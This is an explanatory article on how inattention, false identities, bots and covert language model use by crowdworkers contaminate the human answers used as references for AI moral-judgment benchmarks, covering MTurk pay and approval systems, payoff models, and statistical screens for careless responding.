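# Inattention, bots, fraud and covert language model use among online crowdworkers

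## Crowdwork and the human answers that models are compared with

Online crowdwork means paying many people small sums to do short tasks over the internet, such as filling in a survey, labelling a picture or judging whether someone in a story acted wrongly. Psychologists and political scientists recruit crowdworkers as study participants because they are cheap and quick to reach. People who build and test artificial intelligence also recruit them to find out what humans value, and then compare a model's moral judgments with the workers' answers, which serve as the human reference.

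Comparing a model's answers with crowdworkers' answers assumes that each crowdworker's answer expresses what some person thinks. Often it does, but some workers answer without reading, some lie about who or where they are, and some answers are filled in by scripts or, now, written by large language models (LLMs). Such answers do not express the considered view of the person credited with them, so they contaminate the reference. A model's score against a contaminated reference may understate or overstate its agreement with people, depending on the kind of bad answer.

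### How a task runs

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was the best-known platform for two decades. Amazon launched it in late 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes a marketplace where employers, called requesters, posted surveys, data collection, AI training and content moderation tasks for approved workers. Kauffman turned to MTurk in 2015, after an illness, and relied on it as a full-time job. At one time, more than 500,000 people had signed up.

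A requester wrote the task, which Amazon called a HIT (human intelligence task), set a price and decided how many workers should do it. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the most commonly used filters for screening workers: the number of HITs a worker had completed successfully, the percentage of past work that requesters had approved, and the worker's location. Requesters could also add their own qualification test. A worker who met the requirements accepted the task, did it and submitted the result. For a survey on an outside website, the submission was often just a code that proved completion.

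The requester then approved or rejected each submission, and approval released the payment. Amazon advised reviewing in small batches, and let requesters approve everything from a trusted worker at once. If a requester did nothing for 30 days, the submission was approved automatically. Automatic approval still applies now that the platform has closed. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives requesters until 30 October to decide on the last submissions, after which they are approved automatically.

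CloudResearch, a company that sells survey samples and recruiting tools, warns requesters that a rejected worker gets no pay for the time spent and also suffers a lower approval rating, which can shut them out of later studies. The approval rating is the share of a worker's submissions that requesters approve. According to CloudResearch, this rating and the count of approved HITs made up a worker's whole reputation on MTurk. If one requester rejected ten submissions from a worker with 190 approvals and no earlier rejections, the worker's rating would fall from 100% to 95%. In its petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, the workers' group Turkopticon asked Amazon to cap the number of rejections that could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything.

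The approval rating recorded requesters' decisions, and survey workers could get approved without much effort. A requester can check a transcription against the recording, but an opinion has no right answer, so rejecting one requires other grounds, such as a failed attention check (a question with a known answer, included to test whether the respondent is reading). Many submissions will have been approved because nobody checked them. A high approval rating is therefore decent evidence that a worker rarely gave requesters reason to complain, but weaker evidence that the worker read the questions.

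### Panels and marketplaces

MTurk was an open labour market in which surveys were one kind of work among many. In a direct panel, such as Prolific or CloudResearch Connect, one company recruits people for research, checks them, keeps their records and pays them. Prolific reports that it invites 13% of the applicants on its waiting list and that 55% of those pass onboarding, or about 7 in every 100 applicants. Onboarding includes a live video selfie matched to a government identity document, phone and email checks, a search for duplicate accounts, and screening for speeding, low effort and misuse of AI. These are the company's own figures about a product it sells, and they cover entry to the panel rather than participants' behaviour in later studies.

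Prolific also handles rejection differently, limiting how many submissions a researcher may reject in a study and approving submissions automatically after 21 days. A researcher can instead ask a participant to "return" a submission, or withdraw it without pay. Prolific's *Submissions guide* notes that many participants would do this to avoid a rejection. Prolific removes participants who collect too many rejections.

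A marketplace such as Lucid resells respondents whom many other companies have recruited. A researcher might order a thousand American adults with fixed quotas for age and sex, and the marketplace routes those companies' recruits to the survey. The companies set the reward, so the researcher normally has no control over what participants receive, which the University of Pittsburgh's research review office asks researchers to declare. The researcher also usually has no individual approval records to use for screening, and may not learn where a given respondent came from.

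All three arrangements produce opt-in samples, in which people sign themselves up. They differ in who knows the respondents, who pays them and who can exclude bad respondents, so a contamination rate measured on one is a poor guide to the rates on the others.

### From answers to a human reference

The ETHICS benchmark shows how a large set of crowdworkers' answers becomes a standard for models. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected more than 130,000 examples in spring 2020, most of them on MTurk, from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Workers first passed a qualification test. They then wrote short scenarios under five headings: justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, each wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which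 the narrator does not. (A further 11,000 longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.)

Other workers relabelled what the writers had produced. For justice, duty and commonsense morality, five people judged each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. This is a sensible guard against a single inattentive worker, whom the other four can outvote. It works less well against several at once, because five people clicking at random on a two-way question will still split four to one or better three times in eight. The vote also doesn't show why workers agree, so an example would probably pass if all five had pasted the question into the same chatbot.

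To check whether the labels depended on culture, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten MTurk workers from India relabel each short commonsense example in the test set. The majority label matched the existing one 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than different values. The model results are now dated. On the ordinary commonsense test, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-3 scored 73.3% after seeing examples in its prompt, and RoBERTa-large, a smaller model trained on the dataset, scored 90.4%.

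*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used far fewer people and relied on vetting them closely. The researchers gave MTurk workers 104,000 everyday situations and asked for rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Candidates took a paid test with a quiz on the guidelines, then worked in a trial pool where the researchers read everything they wrote. Of the 137 workers who took part, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. They produced 292,000 rules, an average of over 2,100 each, so one person's habits could affect thousands of entries. The researchers also collected judgments from 50 workers on each of 400 rules, which makes it possible to study how people differ.

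Some of these labels are workers' guesses about common opinion, not their own opinions. Forbes and colleagues asked workers what portion of people would probably agree with a rule. For the well-being part of ETHICS, workers ranked scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical American. A model that matches such labels has therefore done something somewhat different from sharing the workers' values.

Crowdsourced judgments can also be used to train models. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million of them and tested it on examples it had not seen. Delphi's accuracy, measured as agreement with the crowdsourced judgments, was 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. If those judgments contained systematic errors, a model that had learned the errors would score higher for repeating them.

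In 2023, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with existing human ratings. The scenarios came from five papers published between 2015 and 2022, and the correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95. People and GPT-3.5 disagreed on some scenarios with competing intuitions. For example, people condemned a coach who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues called the finding "just one anecdote" and concluded that models were unlikely ever to replace human participants fully. Their article names the five source papers but not the platforms the raters came from, so readers have to check each study to judge the quality of the human ratings.

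These model scores are all out of date, but researchers still use the human data. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compares newer models with the judgments that 50 workers gave on each of the 400 rules, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) builds its test from ETHICS. ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and the ratings behind the 2023 result all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so covert chatbot use is very unlikely to have affected them, though inattention and false identities could have. Researchers have to consider all three problems in answers collected since then.

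### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of human answers that a model's answer matches. If 70 of 100 people call an action wrong and the model does too, it scores 70% on that item, the highest score any single answer could get. Benchmarks such as ETHICS avoid this ceiling by discarding contested items and scoring against one consensus label. Guessing on a two-way question yields 50% on average, so scores need to be compared with that baseline.

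To correlate item averages, a researcher averages the human ratings of each scenario and calculates the correlation coefficient r between those averages and the model's ratings. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. A high r means that the model's ratings put the scenarios in roughly the same order and at roughly the same relative distances as people's ratings do, but the ratings themselves can still differ. If people rate three acts −3, −1 and 2 and a model rates them −4, −2 and 1, r is exactly 1 even though each of the model's ratings is one point lower. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of the average ratings of 940 people with the ratings of two older models, one of them the version of GPT-3.5 behind the 0.95 result. The correlations were high, but the ratings differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations.

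Averages also conceal disagreement among people. An act that half the raters score 4 and half score −4 has the same average as an act that everyone scores 0. To see the difference, researchers compare whole distributions of answers. A simple measure is the total variation distance:

D = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k and qₖ is the share of the model's runs that do. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If people split 60 to 40 and the model gives the majority answer every time, D is 0.4. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found that separate runs of GPT-3.5 gave nearly identical answers to nuanced questions about politics and morals. On an ordered scale, researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps apart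 the answers are.

None of the three measures includes the reasons given for a label. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* treats the final label as one layer of evidence and separately compares the moral grounds that annotators and models give for it.

### Five sources of contamination

Bad answers reach a human reference by five routes, and a screen built for one may be useless against another.

| Source | What goes wrong | Evidence that can expose it | Main remedy |
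|---|---|---|---|
| Careless human | A real, eligible person does not read or think | Failed attention checks, contradictions, implausible speed | Shorter and better-paid tasks, exclusion of careless answers |
| Human with a false identity or location | The answer may be sincere but comes from outside the intended population, or from one person with several accounts | Internet addresses, duplicate accounts, biographical details that change | Identity and location checks |
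| Scripted bot | A program fills in the form by fixed rules | Senseless or repeated text, mechanical timing | Technical barriers, open-ended questions |
| LLM-assisted human | A real person submits an answer that a language model wrote, chose or reworked | Records of pasting and typing, traces in the wording | Clear rules, tasks that make outside help awkward |
| AI agent respondent | A system built on a language model completes the whole survey | Records of mouse and keyboard behaviour, questions designed to separate people from models | Control over who answers, and where |

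Attention checks don't catch a conscientious person who lies about their country of residence, because that person reads the questions carefully. An identity check catches the false resident but not a verified panel member who pastes each question into a chatbot. Researchers could once spot scripts by their senseless free-text answers, but a language model writes fluent and relevant prose, often better than a careless human's. The categories can also overlap in one submission, as when a worker with a false address uses an LLM to answer in good English.

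These problems also affect the data in different ways. Random clicking adds noise, people who lie about where they live add real opinions from the wrong population, and language model use adds answers that resemble those of the models being tested. Readers can learn little from a single combined figure for "bad data" about how these problems changed the measured agreement between people and models.

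### From flagged share to true share

Any screen makes two kinds of error, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the screen flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The share of answers flagged in a study is therefore not the share that is bad. If p is the true share of bad answers, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, then the flagged share f has two parts:

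f = p × S + (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (f − F) / (S − F)

If a detector of model-written text has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it flags 10% of the answers in a study, the estimated true share is 5/70, or about 7%. If the false-positive rate is instead 9%, the estimate drops to 1.5%. If the false-positive rate is 5% but the detector catches only 30% of model-written answers, the estimate is 20%. The same flagged share can therefore reflect a negligible problem or a serious one. The estimate is negative when the false-positive rate exceeds the flagged share, which indicates that chance or a wrong error rate has distorted it. When the sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, the detector provides almost no information about the true share.

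The correction works only if S and F are accurate for the people and the kind of contamination being studied. An attention check that catches most careless humans may catch almost no AI agents, so its sensitivity to careless humans can't be used as an estimate of its sensitivity to AI agents. False flags also harm workers. In the first of the three cases, where 7% of answers are truly bad, about 46% of the flagged answers come from people who did nothing wrong. A requester who rejected every flagged answer would withhold these people's pay and lower their ratings.

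## Pay, piece rates and the incentive to cut effort

Most online surveys and labelling tasks pay a piece rate, a fixed amount for each approved submission, so a worker who finishes sooner gets the same money and can start another task. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that piece rates encourage efficiency but risk rushed work. Hourly pay removes that risk but gives workers a reason to go slowly. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, point out that a worker on a fixed reward does better by submitting barely acceptable work and moving on than by improving it.

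### A simple payoff model

Suppose a task pays w and takes t minutes to do honestly. A worker can also take a shortcut, such as clicking through the questions without reading them, which takes only s minutes. The requester rejects the shortcut with probability q. The worker then gets nothing for it and also loses L in later earnings, because a lower approval rating closes off other tasks. If requesters always approve honest work, the shortcut pays better per minute when

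(w(1 − q) − qL) / s > w / t

Take a reward of $1, an honest time of 10 minutes, a shortcut time of 2 minutes and a later loss of $5. Honest work earns $6 an hour. If requesters reject 1% of shortcuts, each shortcut brings in 94 cents on average for two minutes' work, or about $28 an hour. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even chance of rejection:

q = (1 − s/t) / (1 + L/w)

Here that is 0.8/6, or about 13%. Below that rate of rejection, the shortcut pays better.

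Raising the reward does not necessarily help. If the task pays $2 and L stays at $5, the break-even chance rises to 23%, because each minute saved is now worth twice as much. That assumes the worker can immediately start another task that pays as well, as in a large batch of labelling work. Many surveys accept each person only once, so the worker spends the eight minutes saved on other work. If that work pays $6 an hour, those minutes are worth 80 cents whatever the survey pays. Doubling the survey's reward then lowers the break-even chance from 13% to 11%, because the worker has more to lose from a rejection.

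Real workers are less calculating than the model assumes. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, found that workers responded clearly to price but not to how long a task took. Some people also answer carefully because they find the questions interesting or think it right to do so. The model shows the direction of the financial incentive, but not how many people act on it.

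### What workers earn

The most detailed record of MTurk earnings comes from a browser plugin that logged when workers accepted, submitted or gave up each task. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) reports plugin data from 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The workers had chosen to install the plugin, so they may not be typical.

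Tasks that workers started and then returned without submitting made up 12.8% of the total but took 45,778 of the 143,981 recorded hours, almost a third. Some of those hours were probably not work. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the average over six minutes, which suggests that workers had left a few open for a very long time. Gaps between tasks, when workers were searching or waiting for pages to load, added about 4,600 hours.

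Pay also varied widely by requester and type of task. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but fairly few low-paying requesters posted much of the work. Surveys paid a median of $4.88 an hour, compared with $1.24 for one very large set of data transcription tasks. So people who mostly answered surveys probably earned more than the $2 figure suggests, though the typical survey still paid less than the minimum wage.

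*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) later found a similar share of unpaid time. In that study, 100 MTurk workers ran a plugin for a week while they completed 40,903 tasks. They spent 33% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking through lists of tasks and managing payments. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour for paid time alone and $2.83 with the unpaid time included.

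Unpaid time spent searching for tasks lowers everyone's earnings, but it also makes shortcuts less attractive, so they pay best when workers can go from one task to the next without searching. Without searching, the worker in the example earns $6 an hour from honest work and $28 with the shortcut. If finding each $1 task takes five unpaid minutes, those rates fall to $4 and about $8.

More recent evidence covers more platforms but gives less detail on hourly pay. Fairwork (2025), a project that rates working conditions on digital labour platforms, assessed 16 of them, including MTurk and Prolific. According to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour standards*, only four could show that workers consistently earned at least the local minimum wage after costs. MTurk was not one of them. This doesn't prove that most MTurk workers earn less than that,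 but the plugin data also suggest they do. The plugin's hourly figures can't be assumed to apply to Prolific, which recruits and pays participants under different rules.

### Whether better pay buys better answers

An early and influential experiment suggested that higher pay does not improve the quality of crowdwork. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid MTurk workers between 1 and 10 cents to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. The pictures were taken two seconds apart, which Watts told The Penn Gazette makes the task quite hard when traffic is slow. Workers on higher pay sorted more pictures, but not more accurately. They also gave a higher figure when asked what the work ought to pay. Mason and Watts attributed the result to anchoring. They argued that the offered price shaped the workers' idea of a fair price, so those on higher pay felt no better rewarded than the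 rest.

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) studied the question again with workers in the United States and India in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*. According to readers' summaries collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, pay did affect data quality this time, once it came close to the minimum wage, and workers now named money as their main reason for using MTurk. These second-hand summaries give no effect sizes, so they are weak support for any particular rate of pay.

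The experiments in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) help to explain the disagreement. In the first, 1,000 MTurk workers were each paid 50 cents to find spelling mistakes in an article where the researchers had planted 20. Some workers learned after accepting the task that they would all get an extra $1, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Others could earn the $1 only by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They also found 1.3 more, but were paid an average of 97 cents per worker in total instead of $1.50.

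Ho and colleagues also told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their pay. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Workers probably put in extra effort to be safe because they usually assume a requester will reject poor work. In the payoff model, q is therefore the chance of rejection the worker expects, which may be much higher than the real one.

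A bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice. A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference to the proofreading, while each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. The effect also depended on the kind of task. Ho and colleagues offered a possible $1 bonus on four tasks and checked whether, among workers without the bonus, those who spent longer did better.

| Task | Did more time go with better work? | Effect of the possible $1 bonus |
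|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Judging whether two pictures are identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers than with a fixed payment of either $0.50 or $1.50 |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear relation | No significant gain (accuracy was already 95.2%) |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear relation | No significant gain (accuracy was 75.4% without it) |

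Money improved work only on tasks where more effort could improve it. Most people could already read the handwriting, and trying harder did not help them understand a difficult accent. The comparison of time and quality is correlational, so it doesn't prove that effort explains why money helped on some tasks and not others, but it fits the results well.

Ho and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no effect because the tasks were easy or the instructions already made clear what counted as acceptable work. Another possible reason, based on the payoff model, is that workers in Mason and Watts's experiment could continue for as long as they liked, so they earned more by working faster. Ho and colleagues used each worker only once per type of task, so working faster earned no extra money from the same requester.

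Yin and colleagues tested bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents on top of a base payment of 1 cent per task. One task was to click a moving target, and the other was to spot five differences between two pictures. Bonus size alone changed neither quality nor effort. But even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and may already have been enough to get workers' full effort. Changing the bonus partway through did affect performance. When it dropped from 32 cents to 4 for the second pair of pictures, workers' scores fell by about 0.8 of a difference relative to those of workers whose bonus stayed at 32 cents.

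Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, measured effort and attention among MTurk respondents and found that both the level and the structure of pay had substantial effects. In value surveys, attention matters most. Effort probably helps when reading a moral scenario, since a reader who misses the word "not" may judge the opposite of what the scenario describes. Better pay could therefore make answers more informative, at least when workers believe that careless answers carry some risk.

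Performance bonuses are harder to use for opinions, because there is no correct answer to reward. A requester could instead tie pay to agreement with other workers. Shaw, Horton and Chen tried this on MTurk, and Ho and colleagues report that penalising workers who disagreed with others made a statistically significant difference to performance, while rewarding agreement did not. But in a value survey, either rule would encourage people to guess the popular answer and hide unusual views, so the data would look cleaner but describe people's values less accurately.

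### Why approval ratings deter so little

The approval rating was the deterrent on MTurk, but requesters seldom rejected work. They had approved 99.4% of the roughly 1.03 million tasks for which Hara and colleagues knew the outcome. At a rejection rate of 0.6%, the shortcut in the example would earn about $29 an hour. Honest work would pay as well only if each rejection cost the worker about $130 in later earnings.

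That calculation overstates the case somewhat. Most of those million submissions were presumably honest, and a requester who checks will reject random clicking more often than careful work. Hara and colleagues also suggest that workers returned some tasks to avoid a rejection, which keeps the approval rate high. Still, requesters have few grounds for rejecting a survey response, and they nearly always pay for AI-assisted submissions too.

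The loss L also varies widely between workers. Many requesters require an approval rating of at least 95%. A newcomer with 19 approvals and one rejection is exactly at that minimum, and a second rejection lowers the rating to about 90%. For a worker with 1,980 approvals out of 2,000, one more rejection barely changes the rating. New workers, including careful ones, therefore have the most to lose from a rejection, while an established worker can take shortcuts indefinitely as long as requesters reject no more than one submission in twenty.

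The number of tasks a worker has completed still helps predict the quality of their answers. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes an experiment by Peer and colleagues on workers whose ratings were all at least 95%. Those who had completed more than 500 tasks gave more consistent answers on survey scales than those who had completed fewer than 100. Requesters who only accept workers with more than 500 completed tasks will probably get better data, partly because careless people drop out or lose their accounts before they reach that number.

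### Dollar pay and the Venezuelan case

Two dollars an hour is far below the legal minimum wage in the United States, but it can be a good wage where local pay is low. Dollars also keep their value when a country's own currency is collapsing. If a requester admits only American residents, people elsewhere can therefore gain by pretending to live in the United States.

The best-known example is Venezuela in 2018, during a wave of location fraud on MTurk. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues reported on the politics blog The Monkey Cage that some respondents in studies meant for Americans had apparently forgotten to switch on the server that hid their location. Almost 18% of the foreign internet addresses were in Venezuela and about 12% were in India. On workers' forums, several Venezuelans explained how they got past Amazon's controls, and one thread discussed having a relative in the United States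 set up the account.

Inflation in Venezuela was then heading towards 1 million percent. Kennedy and colleagues compared the MTurk workers with Venezuelans who played online games to win virtual goods they could sell for real money. The economic motive is plausible, but they inferred it from the timing, the addresses and the forum posts. The country shares are also uncertain, because people who forget to hide their location may differ from those who hide it.

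Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that as many as 80% of those completing an MTurk study misrepresented their identity, demographic characteristics or possessions to qualify. The problem was worst when researchers sought a rare group. Respondents distorted their answers substantially when they could gain financially from a false answer, but not when no money was at stake. Requesters can remove much of the temptation by asking about eligibility before revealing which answer leads to a paid study.

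### Workers' reasons for shortcuts

Pew Research Center found that MTurk was a primary source of income for 25% of the workers it surveyed, and that roughly half made less than $5 an hour. In *Fair payment*, Turkopticon points out that crowdworkers are legally contractors, so minimum wage laws do not protect them, and that workers do not respect requesters who offer extremely low rates. Workers may feel entitled to put in only as much effort as they think the pay covers.

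Honest work can also go unpaid. Fairwork surveyed more than 750 platform workers in 100 countries, and Workplace Insight reports that 31% had experienced non-payment and 38% late payment. Those figures cover many kinds of online work, not just surveys. In the payoff model's example, if requesters wrongly reject 5% of honest submissions, the payoff from honest work falls from $6 to $4.20 an hour, which makes the shortcut more tempting by comparison.

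Workers who write English as a second language have a further reason to use a language model. Clumsy prose can look careless to a requester or suggest that the worker lied about their location, so correcting it reduces the risk of rejection. The opinion is still the worker's if the model only fixes the grammar of their draft, but it may not be if they submit the model's own answer to the question. Many uses fall between these, such as when a model expands a short note into a paragraph and adds reasons the worker had not thought of.

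If instructions don't mention AI, workers must decide which uses are allowed. A worker might reasonably treat a chatbot as another spell checker or translation tool, especially after other requesters have accepted its use. A ban on "AI" that doesn't define the term is not much clearer, because it could cover translation software that a worker needs to understand the questions.

Language models also weaken the deterrent in the payoff model. Clicking at random saves time but raises the chance of rejection, whereas using a chatbot to answer an open-ended question can save time and lower that chance, since it produces fluent, relevant text. If requesters reject model-written answers less often than honest ones, a larger penalty strengthens the incentive to use a chatbot, because workers who write their own answers are penalized more often.

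## How careless responding is measured and how common it is

Careless responding is also called insufficient-effort responding. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, define it as completing a questionnaire without following the instructions, reading the questions or giving thoughtful answers. Researchers can't directly observe respondents' attention online, so they infer it from the pattern of answers, the time taken, or what respondents say about themselves.

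### What the indices compute

A long-string index counts how many times in a row a person gives the same answer. Twenty "strongly disagree" answers in a row are suspicious if the statements cover different subjects or some contradict others, but not if all twenty express much the same view. The index does not detect random clicking, and one stray click breaks a run.

The standard deviation of a person's answers is harder to evade than the long-string index. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who answers all twenty questions with 1 on a five-point scale has a standard deviation of 0. Changing one answer to 2 raises it only to 0.22, and alternating between 1 and 2 raises it to 0.51, while the maximum is 2.05. A low standard deviation therefore identifies nearly uniform answers that the long-string index misses, but someone who clicks all over the scale has a high one and passes.

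Response time helps identify careless responding because reading takes time. Total completion time can miss someone who clicks through nine pages in a minute and then stops to answer the phone. Timing each page separately solves most of this problem. Bowling and colleagues describe a convenient minimum of two seconds per question, or 40 seconds for a page of 20. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) used a more lenient minimum of three minutes for 106 questions and a 75-second video, which left about one second per question. The two-second rule would have required nearly five minutes. Neither minimum catches people who click at random but slowly.

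Synonym indices compare a person's answers to pairs of statements that mean nearly the same thing, such as "I worry a lot" and "I am often anxious". Researchers correlate the two sets of answers or, more simply, calculate the average gap between them. People who click at random tend to answer the pairs inconsistently, but a person who gives the same answer throughout looks perfectly consistent unless the survey also includes pairs with opposite meanings.

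Even–odd consistency applies the same idea to whole scales, which are sets of questions about one trait. For each scale, the researcher separately averages a person's answers to the even-numbered and odd-numbered questions, then correlates that person's two sets of averages across scales. Someone who scores high on half of the anxiety questions should also score high on the other half. But a person who answers 4 to everything on one scale and 2 to everything on the next also gets a perfect correlation if all the questions in each scale are worded in the same direction.

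Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of answers is:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of one person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each answer varies and how the answers vary together. Take two questions whose answers correlate at 0.8. A person one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of 1.1. A person one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other has a D² of 10, because few people combine those answers. The index misses someone who always picks the middle option, because their answers stay close to the average. It may also flag a sincere person with rare views, which is a serious drawback in a survey of values. The sample must be mostly attentive, because m and S are calculated from everyone's answers, including careless ones.

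These calculations take little work. *careless* (2023), a free package for the statistical language R, computes all of them except response time.

Researchers can check for careless responding by adding implausible statements to a survey. Bowling and colleagues give the examples "I have never brushed my teeth" and "I work 14 months in a year", and count any answer other than disagreement as a failure. On a seven-point scale, three of the answers express disagreement, so someone answering at random has a 43% chance of passing one such item but only an 8% chance of passing three. Someone who strongly disagrees with everything passes them all, so Bowling and colleagues recommend also including statements that every attentive person would agree with. Literal-minded people can fail even when they read carefully. Douglas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a participant read "All my friends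 are aliens" and reasoned that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere.

Finally, researchers can ask people whether they paid attention. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025) asked respondents whether the researchers should use their data, and 89% of those on MTurk said yes. Douglas and colleagues provided a box to tick if the data were poor, and only 54% of MTurk participants indicated that their data were good. The studies differed in timing and recruitment, but the wording may also matter, because a person who agrees to everything would look attentive on the first question and careless on the second.

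### One answer sheet, two verdicts

In this made-up sheet, two people rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Statements 1 and 5 mean nearly the same thing, as do 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8.

| Statement | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lying is nearly always wrong | 4 | 5 |
| 2. I worry a lot | 4 | 2 |
| 3. People should help strangers | 4 | 1 |
| 4. I enjoy parties | 4 | 4 |
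| 5. It is hardly ever right to lie | 4 | 2 |
| 6. I am often anxious | 4 | 5 |
| 7. We ought to help people we don't know | 4 | 4 |
| 8. I like big social gatherings | 4 | 1 |
| Longest run of identical answers | 8 | 1 |
| Average gap within pairs | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the researcher flags runs of six or more identical answers and average gaps above 1.5. The long-string index then flags only Ann, and the synonym index flags only Ben. Ann may be sincere, because a sociable worrier who values honesty and kindness could agree with all eight statements. Adding the statement "Lying is usually harmless" would help show whether she is. Ben is almost certainly careless, but with so few statements the synonym index would miss some other random clickers, because random answers produce an average gap of 1.6, just above the cutoff.

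Real indices are also only weakly related to each other. Esch and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.27 between the number of attention checks people passed and their score on a scale of inattention, where a perfect match would be close to −1. Self-reports were almost unrelated to either measure. Researchers who use different indices will therefore exclude different people, even if they report the same rate of carelessness.

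### How common it is

Citing Meade and Craig (2012), Bowling and colleagues estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness. They also estimate that far more people are careless for part of a survey. Justin Sulik, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. This was an estimate he gave in an interview, not a new measurement.

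Comparisons of platforms give a much wider range. The largest is the Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), which the table lists alongside the two academic comparisons.

| Study | Respondents | What counted as a failure | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, data from 2019 | At least 10,000 from each of six sources | Any of four: taking the survey more than once, reporting a home outside the United States, several irrelevant written answers, approving of everything | Crowdsourcing platform 7%, opt-in panels 4% to 6%, address-recruited panels 1% |
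| Douglas and colleagues, published in 2023 | About 500 to 575 from each of five sources | Two or more of five attention checks, or any one of up to six other criteria | MTurk 74%, students 47%, Qualtrics 47%, CloudResearch 38%, Prolific 32% |
| Esch and colleagues, data from February 2024 | About 400 from each of four platforms | A score above 11.5 out of 44 on an 11-question scale of answers that attentive people rarely give | MTurk 95%, Pollfish 14%, Qualtrics 9%, Prolific 3% |

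Kennedy and colleagues at Pew read and classified 375,834 written answers to six open-ended questions. Most were genuine, but 6,670 had nothing to do with the question. Some read like product reviews ("Great product"), and 444 were copied from websites. When asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, 117 people pasted in text from online biographies of George Washington. Nearly all the copying came from the crowdsourcing platform. Only seven of the 201 people who copied did so on all six questions, and the researchers thought this inconsistency was more typical of humans than of bots.

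Pew's count of bogus respondents includes people abroad who may have read every question, and it omits anyone who clicked at random but wrote sensible short answers. The true rate of carelessness could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures. When the researchers removed everyone with a foreign internet address, the rate of bogus respondents on the crowdsourcing platform fell from 7% to 4%. Common screens missed most bogus respondents, with 84% passing an attention check and 87% a speed check.

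The two address-recruited panels did much better. Their operators choose people at random from lists of home addresses and invite them, so nobody can join just to collect rewards. One is Pew's own American Trends Panel, which gives Pew an interest in the result. But the other did equally well, and it makes sense that panels closed to people seeking rewards would have fewer bogus respondents. Pew did little checking of its own before counting bogus respondents, so a pollster who cleans opt-in data thoroughly should end up with fewer than Pew found.

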